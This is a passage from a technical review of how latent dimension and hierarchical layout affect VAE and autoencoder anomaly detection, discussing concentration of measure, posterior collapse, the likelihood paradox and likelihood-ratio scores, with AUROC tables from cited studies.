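A VAE's KL term pushes its codes towards a d-dimensional standard normal distribution, in which the squared length ‖z‖² has mean d and standard deviation √(2d). The length ‖z‖ is therefore close to √d, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 however large d becomes. At d = 256, almost every code drawn from this distribution lies in a thin shell between 14 and 18 units from the centre.

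The density is still highest at the centre, where almost no codes fall. At d = 256, the log-density there is about 128 nats higher than at a typical code. A score that flags only codes far from the centre, or only low densities, would rank an OOD input encoded at the centre as the most normal input. A score that flags codes either too close to the centre or too far from it would flag this input.

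Distances between codes concentrate too. Two random codes at d = 256 lie about 22.6 units apart, with a standard deviation of only about 1, and are nearly at right angles to each other. The same geometry dilutes a shift in a single coordinate. A shift of 4 lengthens a typical code from 16 to only about 16.5, an increase smaller than the normal variation in length.

Ascarate and colleagues argue that this geometry makes anomalies hard to separate, and they redesign the VAE to avoid it. They describe each code by its length and d − 1 angles. The training objective keeps the length near √d and pushes all the angles towards a single direction, so that the normal codes form a compact region on the sphere. In their approximation, reducing the angles shrinks the occupied volume much faster than reducing the radius. At d = 20, reducing every angle by 1% removes about 85% of the volume, while reducing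 the radius by 1% removes about 17%.

The method was tested on unusual terrain photographed by a Mars rover and on galaxies that volunteers had labelled "odd". All the models in the table use the nearest-neighbour score described earlier. For FPR95, normal images are the positive class.

| Model | Mars AUROC | Mars FPR95 | Galaxy AUROC | Galaxy FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.681 | 64% | 0.754 | 72% |
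| Standard VAE | 0.664 | 66% | 0.741 | 77% |
| VAE with one angle compressed | 0.712 | 63% | 0.773 | 82% |
| VAE with all angles compressed | 0.764 | 62% | 0.789 | 80% |

Compressing all the angles gave the best AUROC on both data sets, but FPR95 on the galaxies was worse than with a standard VAE. Smaller volume alone cannot explain the AUROC results, because shrinking every code by the same factor would leave the ranking of images, and so the AUROC, unchanged. The method must pull normal codes together more strongly than anomalous ones, much as Deep SAD does.

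The experiments also don't settle how latent size affects the results. The compressed models used 256 dimensions, while the detailed results for the standard VAE on Mars images come from a model with 768, so some of the gain on Mars may come from using fewer dimensions. If concentration is the problem, compressing the angles should help more as d grows, which could be tested by repeating the experiments at several latent sizes.

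### Fitting a density to the codes

The latent density score of an input with code z is −log p(z), where p is a probability density fitted to the training codes. If p is a single Gaussian, this is half the squared Mahalanobis distance plus a constant, so the two scores rank inputs identically. More flexible models can represent codes of normal inputs that form several clusters or a curved shape, but they are harder to fit with the same data.

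Estimating the density of the training codes becomes harder as the latent dimension d grows. Dividing each coordinate into ten intervals creates 100 cells at d = 2 and 100 million at d = 8, where most cells contain no training codes even with a very large data set. The estimate then depends on the density model's assumptions about the space between the codes.

Böhm and Seljak (2020), in *Probabilistic Auto-Encoder*, first train an ordinary autoencoder and then fit a normalizing flow to its codes. A normalizing flow is an invertible network. It turns each code z into a list u of the same length, and training makes these lists follow a standard normal distribution. The density of a code is then

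log p(z) = log p(u) + log |det(∂u/∂z)|

where the last term corrects for how much the network stretches or squeezes the space around z.

One study trained its model on Fashion-MNIST and compared reconstruction error at 4 latent dimensions with latent density at 64.

| OOD images | Reconstruction error, d = 4 | Latent density, d = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.986 | 0.997 |
| Omniglot characters | 0.916 | 0.981 |
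| Clothing flipped left to right | 0.689 | 0.698 |
| Clothing flipped upside down | 0.880 | 0.891 |

Latent density replaced reconstruction error as the more useful score at around 16 dimensions. With 4 dimensions, the decoder turned digits into something like clothing, which produced large errors. With 32, it reconstructed the digits well, so the error no longer helped to detect them, but the density of their codes became very informative. This is the same reversal as in the linear example, now in a non-linear network, although Böhm and Seljak give AUROCs for only one latent size per score.

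They also explain why the latent space should not become too large. In a Gaussian model, a direction with variance λ contributes on average

−½[1 + ln(2πλ)]

to the log-likelihood of normal data. This is about −1.4 at λ = 1 but +5.5 at λ = 0.000001. Directions that hardly vary can therefore dominate the density, even if they make no visible difference to the image. Compressing the data first removes many of them. This seems to contradict the finding that low-variance directions help the Mahalanobis distance, but both can be true. Such directions help when OOD inputs depart from the normal range in them, and they hurt when they mostly contain noise or OOD inputs vary even less.

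As the latent size d approaches the number of pixels, the model becomes an ordinary normalizing flow on images. Such flows often give MNIST digits a higher likelihood than the clothing images they were trained on, so latent density should eventually get worse at out-of-distribution detection as d grows. *BUSSARD* (2026) reports that performance peaks at an intermediate size for a similar combination of autoencoder and flow. It detects unusual relationships between objects in a scene, which it describes with 900 numbers. Small codes performed worse than larger ones, and the paper uses 512 numbers, but performance fell again at 900, the size of the input.

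### Density in a classifier's features

A stronger density model does not remove the difficulty. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) trained a diffusion model on 512 features from an image classifier and used it to calculate the density of each test image's features. It compared the diffusion model with a Gaussian that treats the features as uncorrelated, and with kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability on every training example. "Near" OOD images resemble the training data more closely than "far" ones.

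| Score (AUROC) | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion density | 0.873 | 0.917 | 0.522 | 0.638 |
| Gaussian density | 0.692 | 0.754 | 0.709 | 0.772 |
| Kernel density | 0.596 | 0.608 | 0.507 | 0.508 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.816 | 0.932 |

The diffusion density worked well on CIFAR-10 but was close to chance on near-OOD images for ImageNet-200. Järve and colleagues suspect that the diffusion model was too small or needed more training. The nearest-neighbour distance did well with the same features, which supports this explanation because it shows that the features contained information needed for detection that the density model did not capture. All of these scores used 512 features, so the experiment does not show how they would change with the number of features. The features also came from a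 classifier trained with labels, whereas an autoencoder is trained without them.

Even with a perfect density estimate, the ranking of inputs depends on the coordinates. Järve and colleagues prove that ranking by density gives the best possible AUROC if OOD inputs are spread uniformly over the space. The best score is always the ratio of the OOD density to the normal density, and a uniform OOD density makes the numerator constant. But stretching the space unevenly changes both densities, so one point can have a higher density than another before the stretch and a lower one after. An encoder stretches the space in this way, so two autoencoders with the same d can rank the same inputs differently.

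Density seems to work better on data with fewer dimensions. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, fitted normalizing flows to 47 tabular datasets, most with fewer than 100 columns. The flows had the highest average AUROC of 14 methods, at 0.858. Kim and colleagues attribute this to fewer dimensions and weaker correlations than in images. Tables and images differ in both respects, so the comparison does not separate the two causes.

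### Testing a code as a sample of noise

A large latent space is an advantage if the score treats the coordinates as repeated measurements. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) train a continuous normalizing flow, which turns random noise into images through a smooth, reversible process. Running it backwards turns a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels into 3,072 noise values. If the image resembles the training data, these values should look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

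The method checks this with two statistics. The Anderson–Darling statistic compares the sorted values with those expected from a Gaussian distribution. The other detects regular patterns among the values, which independent noise would not contain. The method ranks each statistic against its values for normal images and uses the higher rank as the score.

Suppose an OOD image raises the variance of every value by 10%. The average squared value then rises by 0.1, while its normal spread is √(2/d). The ratio is

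0.1 × √(d/2)

which is 0.4 at d = 32 but 3.9 at d = 3,072. The same test would almost never notice a shift of four standard deviations in a single value, since that ratio is only 0.2 at the larger size. More dimensions therefore help this score when an OOD input changes the whole code slightly, and hurt when it changes one coordinate a lot.

With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, the method had an AUROC of 0.946 on photographs of house numbers, while the likelihood from the same flow had 0.105. On photographs of faces, the AUROCs were 0.671 and 0.496. The method also flagged some normal CIFAR-10 images with large areas of constant colour, because the flow did not turn those areas into proper noise. This is another case of spurious sensitivity, since a plain background does not make an image OOD.

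*Anomaly detection in time-series via inductive biases in the latent space* (2026) applies a similar test to sequences of measurements, and can detect anomalies even when the model assigns them a high density. In both methods the designer cannot choose the latent size freely, because an invertible flow needs as many latent values as data values. Compressing the images to 32 numbers first would make the flow easier to train, but each test would then have only 32 values instead of 3,072.

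## Does a VAE use extra latent dimensions, and do they correct its likelihoods?

Every active dimension adds to a VAE's KL term, so the model should leave extra dimensions unused once they no longer improve reconstruction enough to offset that increase. The ELBO, which serves as the detection score, should then stop changing as dimensions are added. But detection performance can level off below chance, because VAEs and other generative models often give OOD images higher likelihoods than normal ones. In published comparisons, a larger latent space has not corrected this and has often made it slightly worse.

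### When a linear VAE leaves a dimension unused

A dimension is usually said to undergo "posterior collapse" when its code distribution returns to the prior for every input. Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, worked out when this happens in the simplest case. Their decoder multiplies the code by a matrix, then adds the average image and Gaussian noise with the same variance τ² in every pixel. The encoder is also linear, and the variances of its code distributions are the same for every input.

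They prove that the best such VAE matches probabilistic PCA, a version of PCA that treats the discarded directions as noise. Each active latent dimension then represents one principal direction of the data, and the ELBO equals the log-likelihood.

Suppose the data have variance λ along some direction and the designer has fixed τ². If the VAE assigns a latent dimension to that direction, the average squared error along it falls from λ to τ². On average over the training data, the two parts of the ELBO change by

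reconstruction gain = ½(λ/τ² − 1)

KL cost = ½ log(λ/τ²)

The gain exceeds the cost whenever λ is greater than τ². If λ is smaller, the decoder's noise already covers more variation than the data contain, so the best weight for that direction is zero and the dimension stays at the prior. For the ten directions of the earlier linear example, with τ² = 0.5, the amounts in nats are:

| Variance of direction | Reconstruction gain | KL cost | Net gain |
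|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8.5 | 1.4 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 (seven directions) | – | – | unused |

At the optimum, a VAE with d = 3 and one with d = 300 would both use three dimensions, and their ELBOs would match on every input. With more noise (τ² = 2) the VAE would use only two dimensions, and with less (τ² = 0.05) it would use all ten.

Lucas and colleagues argue that the KL term is not the underlying cause of unused latent dimensions. The exact log-likelihood has no KL term, yet maximising it leaves the same directions unused, because the model can account for small variations as noise. They also prove that, in the linear case, the ELBO has no local maxima that the log-likelihood lacks.

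Training can also learn τ² along with the other parameters. Its best value is the average variance of the directions that the code leaves out. The next table uses this value in the same example, with a squared OOD shift of 0.5 in every direction. It again shows the average change in score divided by the score's standard deviation among normal inputs.

| d | Learned τ² | Ratio for ELBO | Ratio for reconstruction error |
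|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 8.0 | 9.4 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 8.0 | 3.5 |

Beyond d = 3, the ratio for reconstruction error falls, but the VAE's ratio stays at 8.0 because the remaining seven directions vary no more than the noise does. If their variances differed slightly, the VAE would use some of the extra dimensions, but its score would barely change, because a shift counts in the KL term if the code captures it and in the reconstruction term otherwise.

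### Unused dimensions in non-linear VAEs

Lucas and colleagues then trained non-linear VAEs with 200 latent dimensions on MNIST, after applying a transformation that spreads out the pixel values. They counted a dimension as collapsed if its KL term was below 0.01 for at least 99% of the images. The table gives the share of collapsed dimensions, averaged over five runs.

| Fixed or initial τ² | Collapsed, τ² fixed | Collapsed, τ² learned |
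|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 74% |
| 1 | 27% | 48% |
| 0.1 | 3% | 29% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 23% |
| 0.001 | 0% | 27% |

With fixed noise, the VAE uses fewer dimensions when the noise is larger, as the linear theory predicts. With learned noise, τ² always ended between 1.18 and 1.32, but the number of dimensions in use ranged from about 52 to 154, depending on the starting value of τ². The linear theory does not predict this dependence, so non-linear training must settle into different solutions. Two studies that use the same d can therefore train VAEs with very different numbers of active dimensions.

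Dai and Wipf (2019), in *Diagnosing and Enhancing VAE Models*, reach a stricter conclusion under stronger assumptions. They suppose that the images have n pixel values but lie exactly on a smooth surface of r dimensions, that the networks can represent any smooth function, and that training finds the optimum for the true distribution of images. They also let training choose τ². Because reconstruction can then be perfect, τ² shrinks towards zero. With k low-noise latent dimensions, the loss (the negative ELBO) behaves like

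½(n − k) log τ²

As τ² approaches zero, its logarithm becomes very negative, so a smaller k gives a lower loss. For example, at τ² = 0.0001 each unnecessary dimension adds about 4.6 nats to the loss. But if k is less than the intrinsic dimension r, the code cannot represent every image, and the squared error divided by τ² grows without limit. The best k is therefore r. The encoder fills any remaining latent dimensions with noise of variance 1, and the decoder ignores them.

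This seems to conflict with the finding that less noise makes a VAE use more dimensions, but Dai and Wipf assume the data has no variation outside the r-dimensional surface. Real photographs vary slightly in many directions, and reducing the noise makes more of that variation worth encoding.

Dai and Wipf tested the predicted plateau on Fashion-MNIST and on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity face photographs. The realism of the generated images stayed fairly stable once d was large enough, including at sizes well above 16 on Fashion-MNIST. This supports the idea that a VAE can handle spare dimensions, but they did not measure OOD detection. They also warn that a far too large d makes training harder, and that a very complex decoder could memorise the training images even with d = 1.

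Their analysis is also a reason for caution about using likelihood as a score. When τ² is very small, a tiny improvement in how closely the model fits the surface outweighs any improvement in how it spreads probability over the surface. A VAE can therefore learn which images are possible without learning how common each one is.

### The likelihood paradox

A stable score is useful only if it ranks inputs in the right order. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that likelihood often ranks them in the wrong order. They trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on one set of images and measured the likelihood it assigned to another. The table gives the negative log-likelihood in bits per pixel value, so lower numbers mean higher likelihoods.

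| Training data | Normal test images | OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.96 | 1.83 (MNIST digits) |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.46 | 2.39 (SVHN house numbers) |

Over the 784 pixels of a Fashion-MNIST image, the difference adds up to about 880 bits, with the digits getting the higher likelihood. The effect is not symmetric, since a model trained on house numbers does not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher likelihood than house numbers. The effect was present throughout training, so stopping early would not have prevented it.

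Nalisnick and colleagues found the same paradox in VAEs and in PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from the pixels before it. Glow's latent code has as many values as the image, and PixelCNN has no latent code. A poor choice of latent dimension therefore cannot be the general cause of the paradox, though the latent dimension could still affect its severity in a VAE.

### Fifty times as many dimensions

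Csiszárik, Benkő and Varga (2019) tested this directly in *Negative Sampling in Variational Autoencoders*. The paper mainly proposes showing a VAE abnormal examples during training, but they also trained ordinary VAEs of five sizes on Fashion-MNIST and used MNIST as the OOD data. In the table, the likelihood score is the ELBO and the KL score is the KL term alone.

| d | AUROC, likelihood | AUROC, KL | KL, normal images | KL, OOD images |
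|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 15.6 | 31.9 |
| 50 | 0.35 | 0.76 | 16.1 | 19.4 |
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.73 | 16.1 | 18.7 |
| 250 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 18.0 | 17.4 |
| 500 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 17.7 | 18.8 |

The KL term for normal images rose by only about 2 while d grew fiftyfold. We would expect this if most of the extra dimensions were unused, but we can't tell from the total how many dimensions contribute to it.

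Detection by likelihood was below chance at every size. Only d = 10 was run more than once, and its AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.05 over five runs. The drop from 0.46 to about 0.35 is therefore probably real, but the differences among the four larger sizes could be noise. The KL score moved up and down with no trend. At d = 10, the standard deviation was 0.09 for its AUROC and 16.9 for the average KL term on OOD images, so single runs at the other sizes cannot establish a pattern.

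With the extra dimensions, the negative ELBO of normal test images rose from 0.44 to 0.48 bits per pixel, an increase of about 31 bits per image. A larger VAE can in principle match a smaller one by ignoring the dimensions it does not need, so the larger models either trained less well or generalised less well. For the digits, the negative ELBO fell from an average of 0.45 to between 0.38 and 0.42. Both changes move the ranking further in the wrong direction.

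Most of the score comes from reconstruction. If the KL values are in nats, as is usual, the KL term makes up only about 7% of the negative ELBO for normal images. Changing the noise model, which determines how the ELBO measures reconstruction, can therefore affect detection far more than changing d. At d = 10, replacing the Bernoulli noise model used in the sweep with a Gaussian one raised the likelihood AUROC from 0.46 to 0.98.

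The Bernoulli model treats each pixel's brightness, from 0 to 1, as the probability that the pixel is white. A mid-grey pixel therefore adds one bit to the reconstruction loss even when the decoder reproduces it perfectly, whereas a perfectly reproduced black or white pixel adds nothing. Digits are mostly black and white, and clothing has many greys, so this probably explains much of the digits' likelihood advantage. Under a Gaussian model with fixed noise, the reconstruction loss is the same for every perfectly reproduced image.

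However, Gaussian noise does not always help. It lowered the likelihood AUROC from 0.59 to 0.25 when CIFAR-10 was the normal data, house numbers were the OOD data and d = 100. It also lowered the KL score's AUROC from 0.61 to 0.26 on Fashion-MNIST.

In a second comparison, Wang, Dai and colleagues trained VAEs with 64 and 512 latent dimensions and measured the AUROC of their likelihoods on six pairs of colour data sets (*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*). TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

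| Normal data | OOD data | d = 64 | d = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| TinyImageNet | SVHN | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The larger latent space lowered the AUROC in five of the six pairs, including all four where likelihood already ranked OOD images above normal ones. The table doesn't report the variation between runs, so small differences such as 0.04 versus 0.01 mean little on their own.

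### Two dimensions against thirty-two

These comparisons begin at d = 10 or d = 64, where a VAE may already have all the dimensions it can use. Tonnaer's thesis chapter "Anomaly Detection with Variational Autoencoders" compared d = 2 with d = 32. Each experiment treated one MNIST digit as the anomaly and the other nine as normal, and used the ELBO as the score.

The VAE with two latent dimensions almost always detected the anomalous digit better than the one with 32, which was sometimes hardly better than chance. Tonnaer found that when the anomaly was the digit 7, the ELBOs of normal and anomalous images overlapped almost completely with 32 dimensions.

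The reconstructions may explain this. With two dimensions, the decoder turned an anomalous digit into something like a normal one, which made the reconstruction term much worse, whereas with 32 it reproduced the anomaly quite well. The smaller model's images were blurrier, but Tonnaer saw no sign that the blur harmed detection. When the anomaly was the digit 1, the AUROC came close to 0 in one case, meaning that most 1s were scored as more normal than the normal digits. This resembles the likelihood paradox within a single data set, since a 1 is little more than a single stroke.

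Photographs of 3D-printed products gave the opposite result. Tonnaer reports these AUROCs for five kinds of defect:

| Defect | d = 2 | d = 32 | d = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink hole | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Dirty spot | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Discoloured line | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Edge erosion | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Print line | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

Tonnaer suggests that two dimensions are too few to represent the normal products properly. An increase from 32 to 64 changed little.

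These results are consistent if the number of active dimensions matters more than d itself. The MNIST VAE of Clapham and colleagues used only about eleven dimensions even at d = 128. Raising d from 2 to 32 would therefore add perhaps nine active dimensions, enough to let the decoder copy unfamiliar digits, while raising it from 32 to 64 or from 50 to 500 would add almost none. The added dimensions would help if they captured normal variation, as for the printed products, and hurt if they captured features that anomalies share, as for the digits. Counting the active dimensions at each latent size would test this explanation.

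### Is the model wrong, or the score?

Researchers disagree about why OOD images get high likelihoods, and their explanations lead to different expectations about latent size. Zhang and colleagues attribute the high likelihoods to estimation error. They argue that the true distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs would never produce a house number, so a house number's true likelihood is zero and any positive value is the model's error.

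They show that the mistake can be tiny. Suppose there are a million possible normal images, all equally probable, and 10,000 possible OOD images. A model wrongly gives 1% of the probability to the OOD images, spread evenly among them. Each normal image now has a probability of 0.99 in a million and each OOD image has 1 in a million, so the model assigns every OOD image a higher likelihood than every normal one. Yet it still generates normal images 99% of the time, and the log-likelihood of normal images falls by only 0.01 nats. With 100 possible OOD images, moving just 0.01% of the probability would have the same effect.

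On this account, changing d would improve OOD detection only if it happened to move the misplaced probability away from the relevant OOD images. Choosing the d with the best average ELBO on normal validation images would be unreliable, because errors that rank OOD images above normal ones may hardly affect that average. Other design choices may matter more than d. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which replacing a flow's convolutional layers with fully connected ones improved OOD detection, even though the likelihoods got worse.

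Wang and colleagues offer a different explanation based on typical sets. The typical set of a distribution is the region that contains nearly all its samples, and it does not have to include the points of highest density. The thin shell of VAE codes described earlier is one example. An OOD image could therefore have a high likelihood under a perfect model and still be unlike any normal sample.

If this is right, enlarging the latent space cannot solve the problem, since even a perfect model would have it. The score has to change instead, for example by flagging images with unusually high likelihoods as well as those with unusually low ones. For a CIFAR-10 VAE tested on house numbers, this raised the AUROC from 0.09 to 0.81 at d = 64 and from 0.04 to 0.85 at d = 512. But when the OOD images were faces, it lowered the AUROC from 0.64 to 0.47 at d = 64 and from 0.76 to 0.61 at d = 512.

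Wang and colleagues prefer a test that uses a linear model to predict each of the VAE's reconstruction errors from the ones before it, then checks whether the remaining errors are correlated. For normal images, the remaining errors should resemble uncorrelated noise. On the six pairs above, the AUROC ranged from 0.64 to 0.99 at d = 64 and from 0.61 to 1.00 at d = 512. Changing the score therefore kept the AUROC above chance on every pair, which changing d had not done.

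Zhang and colleagues object that typical sets are an arbitrary way to define what is normal. Suppose a coin that lands heads 75% of the time is tossed many times. The most probable series is all heads, but the typical set contains only series with about 75% heads. Replacing one of these with the all-heads series would give a set of the same size and slightly higher probability, so the typical set's small size and high probability cannot justify calling the all-heads series abnormal. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that two-sided scores may work because they compensate for estimation error, so the success of these scores does not settle which explanation is correct.

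### High density in a thin region

Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* that a model can place high density but almost no probability on OOD images when they are simpler than normal ones, in the sense of having a lower intrinsic dimension. The probability of a region is roughly its density times its volume, and the region containing these simpler images can be very thin.

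Their illustration uses a mixture of two Gaussians in three dimensions. The normal component has a standard deviation of 1 in two directions and 0.001 in the third, like a sheet. The OOD component has a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.001 in the other two, like a wire, and only 1% of samples come from it. Being narrow in one more direction multiplies the wire's density by 1,000, so even with its small share of samples, the density at its centre is about ten times that at the centre of the sheet.

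This also explains the asymmetry that Nalisnick and colleagues found. OOD images that are more complex than the normal ones occupy a region with more dimensions and a larger volume. If the density there were high, the region's total probability would be high too, and the model would often generate such images, which it does not.

Kamkari and colleagues reject poor model fit as the explanation, because flows give OOD images higher likelihoods than their own generated images. But the example from Zhang and colleagues has the same property, since 99% of its generated images are normal images, which have lower probability than the OOD images. The two accounts are still similar, because both involve a small amount of misplaced probability in a small volume. Kamkari and colleagues add a way to recognise it.

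### Combining likelihood with local intrinsic dimension

The method estimates the local intrinsic dimension around each test image, which is the number of directions in which the image could change while staying in the region where the model concentrates its density. For a flow, it computes the Jacobian, the matrix of the output's derivatives with respect to the latent values, and counts the singular values above a threshold. This count is the number of directions in which the output responds appreciably. The method sets the threshold using only normal training images.

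The detector accepts an image as normal only if both its likelihood and its local intrinsic dimension are high. A low likelihood indicates an ordinary OOD image, while a high likelihood with a low dimension indicates that the image lies in a thin region like the wire. The table gives AUROCs for flows.

| Normal data | OOD data | Likelihood alone | With local intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
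| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Omniglot | 0.085 | 0.864 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.391 | 0.655 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 |

The combination corrects most of the reversed rankings without harming the case that already worked, though faces remain hard to tell from CIFAR-10 photographs. Diffusion models gave similar results on most of these dataset pairs. The AUROCs are somewhat inflated because they use the best pair of thresholds for each false-positive rate, which a designer without OOD examples would not know.

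Kamkari and colleagues leave VAEs to future work but suggest applying the same count to the decoder. The count could not exceed the latent dimension d, because the decoder's output can vary in at most d directions. At d = 2, for example, clothing and digits could both have an estimated dimension of 2, which would make the second threshold useless. With a larger d, the estimates could differ, and unused dimensions would do no harm because they barely change the decoder's output. Extra latent dimensions could therefore help this detector even if they didn't correct the likelihood.

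## Does it matter how latent dimensions are divided among layers?

A hierarchical VAE spreads its latent dimensions over several layers, and the division can greatly affect detection. Williamson and colleagues divided a nominal total of 32 dimensions among three layers in different ways and measured AUROCs from 0.569 to 0.948 on the same pair of data sets. The best division differed between data sets, and changing the division in their experiments probably also changed the actual number of latent values.

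### From fine detail to general structure

A three-layer hierarchical VAE generates an image from the top down. It draws the top code z₃ from a fixed prior, uses z₃ to predict a distribution for z₂, uses z₂ to predict one for z₁, and decodes z₁ into an image:

p(x, z) = p(x | z₁) p(z₁ | z₂) p(z₂ | z₃) p(z₃)

In the "bottom-up" version, the encoder infers z₁ from the image, z₂ from z₁ and z₃ from z₂. The lowest layer usually has the most values and records local detail such as edges, while the top layer has few values and tends to record general structure, such as the kind of garment.

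In *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know*, Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues (2021) use this structure to explain why OOD images often get high likelihoods. They trained one hierarchical VAE on Fashion-MNIST and another on MNIST, then gave both models the same images. The two models' features correlated strongly in the early encoder layers and less in later ones. Edges and strokes learned from clothing therefore also describe digits, and the clothing model reconstructs digits surprisingly well.

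The upper layers might distinguish a digit from a garment, but they have little influence on the ELBO. The KL term sums over every latent value, so the layer with the most values dominates it. In Havtorn and colleagues' network for greyscale images, the lowest layer is a 14 by 14 grid with 8 values at each point, or 1,568 in total. The middle layer has 16 values and the top layer has 8. Their label for this layout, 8-16-8, counts only the values at one grid point in the lowest layer.

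### A score that compares the layers

Their solution is to measure how much the fit worsens when the model has to guess the fine detail. The ordinary ELBO takes the codes in all layers from the encoder. A second bound, written here as ELBOₖ, takes only the codes above layer k from the encoder and draws the lowest k codes from the distributions that the upper layers predict. The score is the difference:

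LLRₖ(x) = ELBO(x) − ELBOₖ(x)

The log-likelihood ratio (LLR) subtracts one bound from the other. This cancels log p(x), which both bounds contain, and removes much of the advantage that simple images get from their low-level features. The resulting score is roughly the distance between the lower-layer codes that the upper layers predict and those that the encoder infers from the image, and a high score suggests an OOD input.

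For a clothing image, the upper layers encode, for example, a shirt of a certain shape, and the model can fill in plausible detail. Guessing the lowest layer from the upper ones raised the average code length of a clothing image from 0.420 to 0.476 bits per pixel, or about 44 bits per image. For a digit, the upper layers can only encode a garment, and the average rose from 0.317 to 0.601 bits per pixel, or about 223 bits per image. Digits had the higher likelihood at first, but their code length increased about five times as much.

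On this pair, the AUROC was 0.268 for the ELBO, 0.593 for ELBO₁, 0.712 for ELBO₂ and 0.984 for LLR₁. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and house numbers as the OOD data, LLR₂ reached 0.811 in the standard model and 0.891 in a larger one with ten layers. The score can do worse than the likelihood where the likelihood already works. In a model trained on house numbers, the AUROC for detecting CIFAR-10 photographs was 0.992 for the ELBO and 0.939 for LLR₁. Havtorn and colleagues expect the score to fail when OOD inputs differ from normal ones only in low-level detail.

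### Collapse of the upper layers

The score works only if the upper layers carry information about the image, and training doesn't guarantee that they will. If the lower layers can already reconstruct an image well, whole upper layers can collapse to the prior, as individual spare dimensions do in a single-layer VAE.

*Discouraging posterior collapse in hierarchical Variational Autoencoders using context* (2023) states that, in models whose encoder works from the top down, a layer collapses if and only if its code is independent of the image given the codes above it. The condition does not include the layer's size. For a linear model with two layers, *Beyond Vanilla Variational Autoencoders* (2023) proves that learning the encoder's variance is one cause of collapse.

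Li, Wang and colleagues, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with An Adaptive Likelihood Ratio on Informative Hierarchical VAE*, show how collapse weakens detection. They trained a five-layer model on Fashion-MNIST and reconstructed images from only its top one or two layers. The outputs looked much like T-shirts whether the input was a garment or a digit. The model then predicts the wrong detail for normal images too, so both normal and OOD images get high scores.

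The modified training loss also required the model to reconstruct each image from its upper layers alone, while the network kept the same layers and number of dimensions. The table compares three-layer models using the same score, which combines the likelihood ratios for different values of k.

| Normal data | OOD data | Ordinary loss | Changed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 0.864 | 0.950 |
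| Fashion-MNIST | notMNIST (letters in many fonts) | 0.853 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA faces | 0.398 | 0.721 |
| CIFAR-10 | Places365 scenes | 0.401 | 0.633 |

The number of dimensions in a layer is a poor guide to how useful that layer is for detection. Two models with the same layout can differ greatly in how well they detect the same out-of-distribution inputs, depending on how much information training puts into the upper layers.

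### Dividing a fixed budget

Williamson and colleagues instead kept the training method and varied the layout. They set a total budget of b dimensions for N layers and made each layer r times as large as the one below it. If the lowest layer has l₁ dimensions, layer i has l₁rⁱ⁻¹, and the layers must add up to the budget:

b = l₁(1 + r + r² + … + rᴺ⁻¹) = l₁(1 − rᴺ)/(1 − r)

Solving for l₁ gives the size of any layer when r is less than 1:

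lᵢ = b(1 − r)rⁱ⁻¹/(1 − rᴺ)

For b = 32, N = 3 and r = 0.5, the lowest layer has 32 × 0.5/0.875, or 18.3 dimensions. Each layer above has half as many, 9.1 and then 4.6, and rounding gives 18, 9 and 5. At r = 0.1, the formula gives the top layer only 0.3 dimensions, so that layer gets the minimum of 1 and the split is 28, 3 and 1.

They tested ratios of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, along with five control layouts that did not shrink steadily towards the top. They trained each model from scratch and used the likelihood ratio as the score. The next table gives AUROCs and standard deviations for the greyscale data, with sizes listed from the lowest layer to the top.

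| Layout | Ratio | Fashion-MNIST (against MNIST) | MNIST (against Fashion-MNIST) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28-3-1 | 0.1 | 0.715 ± 0.074 | 0.942 ± 0.011 |
| 24-6-2 | 0.25 | 0.858 ± 0.022 | 0.973 ± 0.013 |
| 18-9-5 | 0.5 | 0.880 ± 0.007 | **0.999** ± <0.001 |
| 14-10-8 | 0.75 | **0.948** ± <0.01 | 0.988 ± 0.010 |
| 8-16-8 | control | 0.917 ± 0.020 | 0.892 ± 0.088 |
| 10-11-11 | control | 0.914 ± 0.004 | 0.921 ± 0.040 |
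| 8-10-14 | control | 0.925 ± 0.022 | 0.837 ± 0.022 |
| 6-13-13 | control | 0.905 ± 0.023 | 0.887 ± 0.007 |
| 13-6-13 | control | 0.569 ± 0.330 | 0.901 ± 0.007 |
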